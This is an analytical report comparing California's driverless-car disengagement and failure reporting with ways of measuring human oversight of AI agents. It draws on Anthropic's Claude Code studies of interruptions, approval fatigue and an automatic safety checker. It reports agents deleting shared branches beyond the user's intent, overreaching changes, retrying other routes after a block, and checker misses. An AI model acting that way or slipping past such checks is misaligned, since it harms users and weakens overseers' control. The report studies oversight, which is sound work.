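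Fenwick makes the same argument about how companies choose their tests. A company that deliberately sends its cars into difficult traffic may learn the most and end up with the best product, but it will report more disengagements and look less ready than a competitor that avoids it.

It is unclear how much harm these incentives did. None of these sources shows that a company told its drivers to delay a takeover to improve its figures, and Apple reported thousands of disengagements a year despite its poor rate. But a regulator shouldn't rely on companies to ignore an incentive to risk other people's safety.

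### The crash in Tempe

Takeovers can also be rare because the test driver isn't watching. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software and the driver did.

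The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an impact it could not avoid, and relied on the test driver to intervene. Uber had also deactivated the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

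The test driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was about a foot from the woman and moving at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

California's reporting rule didn't apply in Arizona, but the crash shows what such a rule can miss. The driver needed to take over several seconds earlier and didn't, so there was no disengagement to count until the car was already hitting her. By California's published measure, those 19 minutes would have looked like good driving. NTSB also found that the driver had been visually distracted throughout the trip. If the software had made a less serious mistake ten minutes earlier and recovered, the log would not have shown that an attentive driver would have stepped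 in.

The NTSB described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It blamed Uber for failing to recognise this risk and for supervising its drivers poorly. Test drivers have less to do as the software improves and may watch it less closely, so a falling disengagement rate could partly reflect takeovers that should have happened but didn't. An inward-facing camera had recorded the Tempe driver's gaze, so companies could measure attention, but California's disengagement reports did not cover it.

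### Simulating what would have happened

A count of takeovers doesn't distinguish a nervous tap on the brake from a last-second rescue. To tell them apart, Waymo worked out what the car would have done if the test driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al.) describes the method.

Engineers give a simulator the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. The simulator runs the same software version as the car and calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. Engineers then check whether that path overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.

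An overlap doesn't necessarily mean a collision. Suppose the software slows down for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to slow. If engineers simulate the slower path and leave the other traffic as recorded, the car behind will drive into the test car. In reality, its driver would probably have braked.

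When the car's path overlaps another road user's, Waymo replaces that road user's recorded movements with a model of how people try to avoid collisions. The model gives the person a reaction time and a limited ability to brake or swerve. If they still collide, engineers estimate the severity from what the car hit and the speed and angle of impact.

In a raw count of disengagements, more than 99.9% would have been events in which the simulation found no contact. The study reports 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, which implies that the test drivers took over more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles. Waymo's broad definition of a disengagement includes every switch out of autonomous mode.

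Of the 47 contacts, 29 were simulated and 18 were real. The real ones were mostly minor, and one happened with no test driver aboard. In the eight most severe contacts, an airbag deployed or would have been expected to. Five of those eight were simulated, because the test drivers seem to have prevented them, and Waymo would have left them out if it had published only its real crashes. Nearly all of the 47 contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by somebody else.

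The method also accounts for the difference between the two takeover policies. For the cautious company, a perfect simulation of the 1,000 takeovers would find the 20 collisions that the drivers prevented. For the other company, it would find 18, and the two real crashes bring the total to 20. The software gets the same score either way, so the company gains nothing by telling its drivers to wait.

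However, a simulation's result can depend on small assumptions. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative rather than definitive, and acknowledge that a difference in reaction time can decide whether two vehicles touch. They use a single predicted response for each situation instead of a range, which is simpler but hides how close some cases were.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), a companion paper, also describes human reactions as a difficulty. It says Waymo checks some of its other assumptions on a closed track, such as whether a simulated car brakes as hard as the real one. Waymo doesn't think simulation or real driving alone is enough to decide whether a car is ready.

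The published figures also count only physical contact. A car that would have run a red light at an empty junction, or stopped in the middle of it, would not be counted. Waymo says it looks for near misses and other problems when it analyses disengagements, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the models of human behaviour are proprietary. A regulator that lets a company use simulations to decide which takeovers to report has to trust the company's simulator.

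### How the DMV changed its mind

In April 2025, the DMV planned to expand disengagement reporting. The text of that plan survives in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a later draft of the rules. Companies would have had to report every month and count any takeover that the test driver considered appropriate. They would have had to include disengagements "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they could no longer leave out those that appeared harmless in simulation. The only exceptions were disengagements for planned tests or on reaching the edge of the permitted area. For each disengagement, companies would have had to choose a primary cause from a fixed list and give the software version.

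This would have given companies a shared definition and made vague descriptions such as "perception discrepancy" less of a problem. But it would have strengthened the incentive to avoid cautious takeovers, because each one would have counted against the company.

The industry was "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, and argued that other measures were more directly connected to safety. Companies pointed out that test drivers often take over for routine reasons or at their own discretion, when nothing has gone wrong with the software. They proposed that the DMV collect reports of system failures instead, and the DMV accepted this in December 2025. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* repeats the argument that counting routine takeovers could be burdensome, and says that system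 failures would reveal more meaningful risks.

In its final explanation, the DMV went further and said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old rule covered only failures and takeovers required for safety, and companies such as Waymo had used that wording to leave others out. Yet the DMV said the rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, a description that fits its own 2025 plan much better. Its criticism is still partly fair, because many companies did report precautionary takeovers, but the state never tried to define more clearly which takeovers safety required before it dropped the measure.

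### What companies report now

The California DMV announced the new rules as a way to focus on safety. The rules also tighten the stages a company must complete before commercial service, let police issue notices for traffic violations, and expand crash reporting. The following measures replace disengagements.

| Measure | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably |
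| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car stops in a travel lane and cannot continue, with how long it stood there and how somebody moved it |
| Hard braking | Each time a car in autonomous mode loses at least 3 metres a second (about 7 miles an hour) while braking harder than 5 metres a second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour |
| Miles travelled | Autonomous miles for each car, with separate totals for testing with and without a test driver |

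During testing, companies must file these reports every month instead of once a year. Reporting begins 120 days after the rules take effect, to give companies time to prepare. For a system failure, they must give the time, the coordinates and a cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather, roadworks and the actions of other road users. For an immobilisation, they must say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was stuck along with others from the same fleet.

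The new measures improve on the old ones in at least two ways. In a summary published in February 2026, the DMV applied all of them except hard braking to commercial service as well as testing, so a fleet no longer disappears from the data when it starts charging passengers. The new definition should also reduce the pressure on test drivers, because taking over from a properly working car just to be safe no longer adds to the company's total.

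### What the new definition may miss

The company now decides whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but it told the DMV that the new term "appears to be entirely subjective" and was perhaps even more problematic than the old one. A company could improve its figures under the old rule by telling its drivers to wait before taking over, whereas now it can do so by attributing fewer takeovers to malfunctions afterwards. The new method is less dangerous for people on the road but harder for outsiders to notice.

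How many disengagements count as malfunctions depends on the definition. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports. It attributed only 14% to faults, where the company clearly said that hardware or software had failed. Another 69% came from what the study calls insufficiencies, such as missing an object or predicting the wrong path. In these cases every component may work as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The software in Tempe had this kind of limitation when it failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle.

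If companies read "malfunction" narrowly, they could leave out most of the takeovers that are evidence of the software's quality. The full definition gives some reason to expect a broader reading, because it includes situations in which the software's driving is "degraded or inhibited". So does the list of causes, which includes bad weather and other drivers' behaviour, neither of which is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. But a company could still argue that it doesn't have to report a takeover that happened because the software mispredicted what a cyclist would do.

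The system-failure measure also still depends on an attentive test driver, because a software failure goes unreported if nobody takes over. The other measures might not have revealed the problem in Tempe either. The car slowed from 45 to 39 miles an hour before the impact, a drop of about 2.7 metres a second, just under the new threshold for hard braking. Under California's new rules, nothing about that drive would probably have been reported until the crash report.

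Hard braking is a useful measure because nobody has to judge why the car braked. But, as SFMTA points out, it can reflect either an excellent response to a child running into the road or a failure to slow down in time for an obvious hazard. The DMV's first version of the rule covered hard braking on roads with any speed limit. The DMV added the 35-mile-an-hour speed-limit threshold after companies objected that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. Apart from freeways, almost no roads in San Francisco have a limit that high, so SFMTA expected very few braking reports from the city, where much of California's autonomous driving has taken place. The city also has many pedestrians, who can die when hit by a car traveling well below 35 miles an hour. SFMTA asked the DMV to at least include any braking that involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist, whatever the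 speed limit, but the final rule kept the threshold.

What counts as an immobilisation is also open to interpretation. SFMTA noted that a car waiting for advice from a remote assistant might not count as unable to continue, even if it blocked a street for 20 minutes. The draft covered only immobilisations in an "active travel lane", and SFMTA asked who would decide whether the lane in front of a fire station was active when no fire engine was coming out.

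The new mileage reports repeat a weakness of the old ones. Companies must locate each system failure to within about 11 metres, but they report their miles only as statewide totals. SFMTA had asked for separate totals for each county and large city, but the DMV did not adopt the proposal. If San Francisco has twice as many failures as San Jose, readers won't be able to tell from the reports whether its streets are harder to drive on or the cars drive there more.

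SFMTA also worried that the public would see less data than before. The DMV is relying on its electronic reporting templates, which define every field in detail, to make companies report consistently. When SFMTA wrote its letter, the DMV had not released the templates for public comment and appeared to intend them only for manufacturers. Without them, an outsider reading a company's monthly total can't tell whether it should include the time the test driver braked for the cyclist.

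## Human interventions as a measure of AI agents

California could count disengagements because a test car has a clear moment when control passes from the software to a person. AI agents have no single moment like that. People can refuse an agent's request to act, stop it while it is working, or correct it afterwards. Safety software can block the agent, and the agent can also stop to ask a question. Anyone counting these events first has to decide which of them are evidence about safety.

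### Five events that resemble a disengagement

Suppose an employee of the online shop asks an agent to work through a backlog of returns.

| Event | What happens at the shop |
|---|---|
| Refused approval | The agent asks to refund $600, and the employee says no |
| Interruption | The employee sees the agent working from last month's list and stops it |
| Correction afterwards | The agent finishes, and the employee tells it that two refunds were wrong |
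| Automatic stop | A spending limit blocks a refund before it goes out |
| Agent's own stop | The agent asks which of two orders a customer means |

An interruption is the intervention closest to a test driver's takeover, because the agent is already acting when the employee steps in. Refused approvals have no real equivalent in driving, because a car in moving traffic can't wait for permission to brake, while an agent can usually wait overnight for permission to send a payment. A correction made after the payment may come too late, since the customers may already have the money.

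Work can continue after an automatic stop. *Wink* (2026) describes a second agent that watches a coding agent and gives it corrected instructions when it drifts from what the user asked for. When an agent stops itself, that is often a sign of good judgement, but an agent that asks about every order saves the employee no time.

Researchers often combine several of these events. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists the "human intervention rate" as a safety measure and defines it as how often a supervisor must step in to approve, correct or undo something. The word "must" leaves as much room for judgement as "requires" did in California's old rule. The definition also counts routine clicks on "approve" together with emergencies. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, uses a similar rate only to describe how much people were involved and what that cost.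 Evidence from real use mostly supports reading the rate this way, rather than as a measure of safety.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, its coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude, where the researchers could analyse only one call at a time. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

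Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also checked fewer actions before they ran. People with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation seems plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the product's default settings at the time required new users to approve actions one by one.

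Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So fewer interventions can accompany better work. But Claude rated how hard those tasks were and whether they succeeded, and people who work for an agent's developer are not typical users.

The researchers also sampled 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns to find out why work stopped.

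| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
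| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

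In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a human and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a human who wasn't there.

The study has other limitations. It covers one company's models, and the data on interruptions come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software work. Anthropic couldn't always distinguish real work from tests, or see whether a customer had someone review the agent's work later. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls.

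*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides a partial outside check. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so here people interrupted more often than the agent asked. The two groups of users differ, and the studies may count the agent's questions differently.

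Baumann and colleagues also counted corrections made afterwards, rejections and reports of failures. Users responded in one of these ways after about 46% of prompts. A measure of interruptions alone would therefore miss about nine-tenths of these users' objections.

### Why the raw rate is a poor safety measure

Judging by Anthropic's figures, if a company's customers all went from beginners to experienced users, their interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%. A regulator who treated interruptions as failures would conclude that the agent had become 80% worse, even if its software had not changed and its users were supervising it better.

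Many interruptions have nothing to do with an error. In Anthropic's table, at least 19% came from people who had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. The largest group combines users who corrected the agent with users who supplied something they had forgotten to mention. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), people stepped in 29 times while agents converted six programs from one programming language to another. They clarified the task in 10 of these cases and corrected an agent that had gone off track in only 6.

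The same experiment shows how easily a developer could lower the number of human interventions. The agents asked for help 125 times, but another agent acting on the user's behalf dealt with 96 of these requests, leaving 29 for people. That agent may have answered well, but the lower number of human interventions is not evidence that it did.

Even when people step in because of a real problem, the problem may not be dangerous. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used agents from several companies. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer wanted (51%). About a third had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command.

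The interruption rate per turn also depends on how long turns are. Suppose a user interrupts an agent once in ten minutes of work. The rate is 10% if the agent does that work in ten turns, but 100% if it does it all in one. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Per-turn rates are therefore hard to compare over time.

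### Whether a person can step in at all

A low intervention rate is reassuring only if someone was in a position to intervene. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests to act, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%.

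Because most of the commands were probably safe, a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. People rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to use their judgement when the question is worth thinking about.

Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

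The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic was also promoting the automatic checker. Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely. But he points out that the checker would still have let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the checker also resists planted instructions.

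The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the general finding. In it, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The share was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The respondents were describing their own habits and aren't a representative sample, but they probably had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

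A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, which leaves users no requests to refuse. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Users presumably refuse far fewer requests as well, although the change was in who checks Claude's actions.

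Automatic stops are no easier to interpret. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the checker on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 40. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. If 10 of the 10,000 calls had been dangerous, the checker would have blocked about 8 of them, and five out of six stops would have been false alarms. One bad plan could also count as three stops, because the agent looks for another way to do the task after a block, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

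Agents' speed and parallel work also make it harder for people to step in. A test driver watches one car and often has a few seconds to react. An agent can delete a folder before its user has finished reading the command, and during a 45-minute turn the user is probably doing something else. A user running five agents can watch only one closely. But an agent can pause before an irreversible action for as long as necessary, so its developer doesn't have to rely on the user reacting in time. Approval fatigue is a reason to save these pauses for the few actions that need them.

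*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of scientists testing agents in a biology laboratory, argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. A pause button doesn't help much if the person overseeing the agent doesn't know when to press it. The paper adds that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent, as the test driver did before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

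### What a reanalysis of 479 disengagements suggests for agents

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They used a simple model for each company:

expected disengagements in month *t* = miles driven × e^(α + β*t*)

Here α sets the company's starting rate and β measures how fast the rate per mile changes. If β is −0.07, the rate falls by about 7% a month. The ranges below are based on the study's standard errors.

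| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove much further than the others. A reader who saw only the number of disengagements would have ranked it last.

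The study also corrects for clustering. The simplest version of the model assumes that disengagements happen independently, which limits how much the monthly counts should vary. Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as this assumption predicts, so Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error by a factor of the square root of two. Waymo's rate had seemed to be falling slightly, but after the correction they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change.

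Developers of agents will probably need the same correction, because copies of an agent share faults. Suppose serious failures fall from 60 one month to 40 the next, with the same amount of use. If the failures are independent, the drop is 2 standard errors, just enough to look like a real improvement. If the variance of the counts is twice what chance would predict, the drop is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

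Pan and colleagues call disengagement a "human-gated surrogate", meaning it misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. Their model adjusts for mileage but not for what each company chose to report. The improvement at Cruise and Pony AI could therefore be partly due to changes in reporting or driving routes.

"Shadow Mode, Disengagement Reports and Geofenced Pilots: Applying Self-Driving Car Trials to AI Agents" argues that the methods used in self-driving car trials would work for AI agents if developers kept suitable records. Developers would have to define a failure beforehand, such as an unsafe tool call or an escape from a sandbox, and record how many hours the agent worked or how many tool calls it made. They should also log the system's version, its tools and permissions, any human intervention, the effects outside the system, the severity of the failure and whether anyone repaired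 the damage. Public registries of agent incidents can help people find similar cases, but they can't provide failure rates because they don't record how much the agents were used.

Many people who use agents don't keep such records. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Building a reportable event

Several proposals cover what to record or report after something goes wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. They sort the causes of incidents into the agent's design, the circumstances of the task and errors in how the agent understood or carried it out. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) would also record how much autonomy the agent actually had at the time and who delegated the work to it.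 Draft industry guidelines described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) make an event reportable regardless of the agent's intent, even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

These ideas, together with Pan and colleagues' records and Waymo's simulations of what the car would have done if the test driver had not taken over, suggest that reportable events would be a better unit than interventions. An event would be reportable if something the agent did, tried to do or failed to do went against the instructions and rules in force at the time, and either caused harm or would have if nothing had stopped it. This definition and the way the table combines its parts are inferences from the evidence, and nobody seems to have tried them in practice.

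| Part of the record | What the developer writes down | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | The instruction or rule that the agent departed from | Pan and colleagues call for definitions in advance; this wording is an inference |
| How it ended | One of the five events, or none | Inference |
| Reason code | For example, a misread request, excessive permissions or planted instructions | Adapted from Ezell and colleagues |
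| Severity | The harm that happened or would have happened | Pan and colleagues; Anthropic has a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the action, and how they checked | Inference, separating two parts of Anthropic's scale |
| Exposure | Sessions, and irreversible actions of the same type, in the same period | Pan and colleagues; the choice of units is an inference |
| Software version | The model, its standing instructions, tools and permissions | Pan and colleagues |
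| Replay | How often the agent causes harm when nobody intervenes | Adapted from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* |

Anthropic's severity scale runs from 0, for a fully reversible change to a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Recording reversibility separately from harm would preserve more information. An email to the wrong customer may be impossible to unsend but do little harm, while a deleted customer database is a serious failure even if the shop has a backup.

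Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but they note that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average can hide the catastrophic ones, so a developer should also publish the number of events at each level of severity.

The replay is the hardest part. A blocked command is fairly simple to replay, because the log contains exactly what the agent was about to do and the developer can run it in a sealed copy of the system. After an interruption, somebody has to work out what the agent would have done next. Waymo had to predict only a few seconds of driving, but an agent might have worked for another hour and asked its user several questions.

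Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) show in *SWE-WhatIf* how difficult it is to simulate the user. They replayed 89 recorded coding sessions with new agents and had a language model play the user. The original messages might not fit the new conversations, so they gave the model a list of what the user had wanted, what would have satisfied them and what had prompted each request.

A second model compared the simulated replies with the real ones and scored their similarity at 53 out of 100. The score fell to 45 when the simulated user had to write three replies in a row. In about half of the replays, the simulated user also asked for extra work that the real user had never wanted. Kim and colleagues still found that their method responded better to changes in an agent's behaviour than the alternatives they tested.

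It therefore seems sensible to keep replays short and stop them when the agent next needs an answer from its user or attempts something irreversible. Developers should also run each replay several times, using the agent version that was in use at the time, because an agent may act differently from run to run. If it deletes the files in 6 of 20 runs, the record should give that fraction rather than a yes or no.

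### Three cases

**A user changes their mind.** An employee asks the agent to draft emails announcing a 20% discount, then stops it halfway because the manager has decided on 15%. This counts as an interruption in the raw rate but not under the new definition, because the agent was following the instructions it had at the time. Such changes are common enough to affect the statistics. Baumann and colleagues found that users changed their goals partway through about 5% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8% of the others.

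A developer could misuse this category to hide real failures, so the log has to include the original instruction. If the employee had asked only for drafts and the agent had sent the emails, the event would be reportable even though the employee later changed their mind about the discount.

The raw human intervention rate depends on who or what catches a mistake. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the user refuses to approve the command, the rate goes up. If an automatic checker blocks it, the rate stays the same. If a colleague notices the deletion the next day and restores the branches, the developer may never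 hear about it.

The reportable event is the same in all three situations, and only the recorded outcome differs. The developer can replay the command in a copy of the server to see what it would have deleted. The severity is low if every branch had already been merged into the main code, and high if one contained a colleague's only copy of a month's work, even though nobody lost anything this time.

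**Nobody notices a wrong payment.** The agent pays a supplier's invoice twice. It doesn't ask for permission, the amount is below the spending limit, and the supplier says nothing. None of the five events takes place, so the session counts as a success under every intervention rate. The payment meets the definition of a reportable event, but nobody can report it until someone finds the mistake.

The shop therefore needs to check payments that nobody questioned. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a month and 20 of them are wrong. An auditor who checks 500 at random has a 37% chance of finding no errors. Checking 1,500 reduces that chance to 5%, in line with the rule of three. The shop could do better by using software to match every payment against its invoices, but many other mistakes, such as bad advice to a customer, can't be checked this way.

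An audit also makes the intervention count more useful. Suppose people and safeguards stop 30 wrong payments in a month, and the audit suggests that another 20 went through. Supervision is then catching 60% of the errors. The next month, people and safeguards stop only 15. If the audit suggests that 10 went through, the agent is making half as many errors and supervision is still catching 60% of them. If it suggests that 35 went through, the agent is making as many errors as in the first month and supervision is catching only 30% of them.

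## Geofenced pilots and staged permits for driverless cars

An audit finds a wrong payment only after the agent has made it. Developers can also limit harm in advance by restricting where a system works, as makers of driverless cars have done for about a decade. They usually start in part of one city, with a trained person at the wheel, and ask a regulator for permission to go further.

### A map boundary and the other conditions

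A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle may not cross. It is one part of a car's operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it to drive in. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's 2026 testing rules, also includes weather, time of day, and road and traffic characteristics in this domain.

Suppose a company designs its cars for central Phoenix, on streets with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, in dry weather or light rain. During a dust storm, a car in the middle of that area is inside the geofence but outside its domain. A car might also drive just as well one street beyond the geofence, if the company drew the boundary around the neighbourhoods it can serve from one depot.

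The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the matching rules for commercial service, lists seven kinds of change that require new approval, and only one is a new area. The others include a new type of road, different hours, an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed, and the lifting of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog.

### How a car detects the edge of its domain

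The map boundary is the easiest limit to enforce. The car locates itself by comparing its sensor readings with a stored map, and its route planner can leave out every road outside the boundary. California makes companies certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved area. A closing time is nearly as easy to enforce, since the company can refuse trips that would end after it.

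Weather is harder because it changes during a trip. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour), takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres a second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop. If fog shortens the distance at which its sensors reliably detect a pedestrian to 30 metres, the car has to slow to 15 metres a second (34 miles an hour). If the fog keeps thickening, the car will eventually be driving too slowly for the road, and it should leave or stop. California requires companies to explain how their cars identify weather this bad.

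Roadworks can be harder still, because the car has to recognise something that may not be on its map. The DMV gives construction zones as an example of a condition a company might have to exclude. But excluding them doesn't help if the car doesn't notice that it has entered one, as happened when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix.

When a car detects that it is leaving its domain, it can hand over to a driver if it has one, or continue to a safe place and stop. It can also contact a remote assistant, who gives it advice or a new goal but doesn't steer. Some companies use remote drivers, who steer the car themselves.

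A minimal risk condition is the stable stop that a car makes when it cannot go on. The DMV's definition doesn't cover the effect on anyone else who needs the road, so a car that stops with its hazard lights on in front of a fire station could meet the definition and still hold up a fire engine. In its deployment rules, the DMV partly deals with this by asking companies to describe how a failing car would move a safe distance out of the traffic lanes, "to the extent practicable".

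### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were inside their geofence, and the company had designed them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. The first lights failed around noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers came more slowly. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

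Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

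SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. It reports more serious consequences than Waymo does. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

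Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages. The same rule can fail in a larger fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant needs 30 seconds per request and a blackout makes each car send ten requests an hour. A pilot with 20 cars produces 200 requests an hour, which two assistants can handle. A fleet of 800 cars produces 8,000 and needs about 67 assistants. If only 20 are on shift, they can answer 2,400 an hour, and most of the cars will soon be waiting.

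Some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The commentary warns that this is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests.

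### California's three stages

The DMV's 2026 rules set out three stages. Before the first stage, a company must test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the intended domain as closely as feasible. It also needs insurance or other proof that it could pay $5 million in damages.

| Stage | Who watches from the driver's seat | Miles needed first, light vehicles | Miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
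|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | Another 50,000, driverless | Another 500,000, driverless |

Heavy vehicles, mainly trucks, are those of 10,001 pounds or more. Up to 400,000 of their miles at each stage may come from other states. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but only for free. Charging them requires a deployment permit from the DMV and separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

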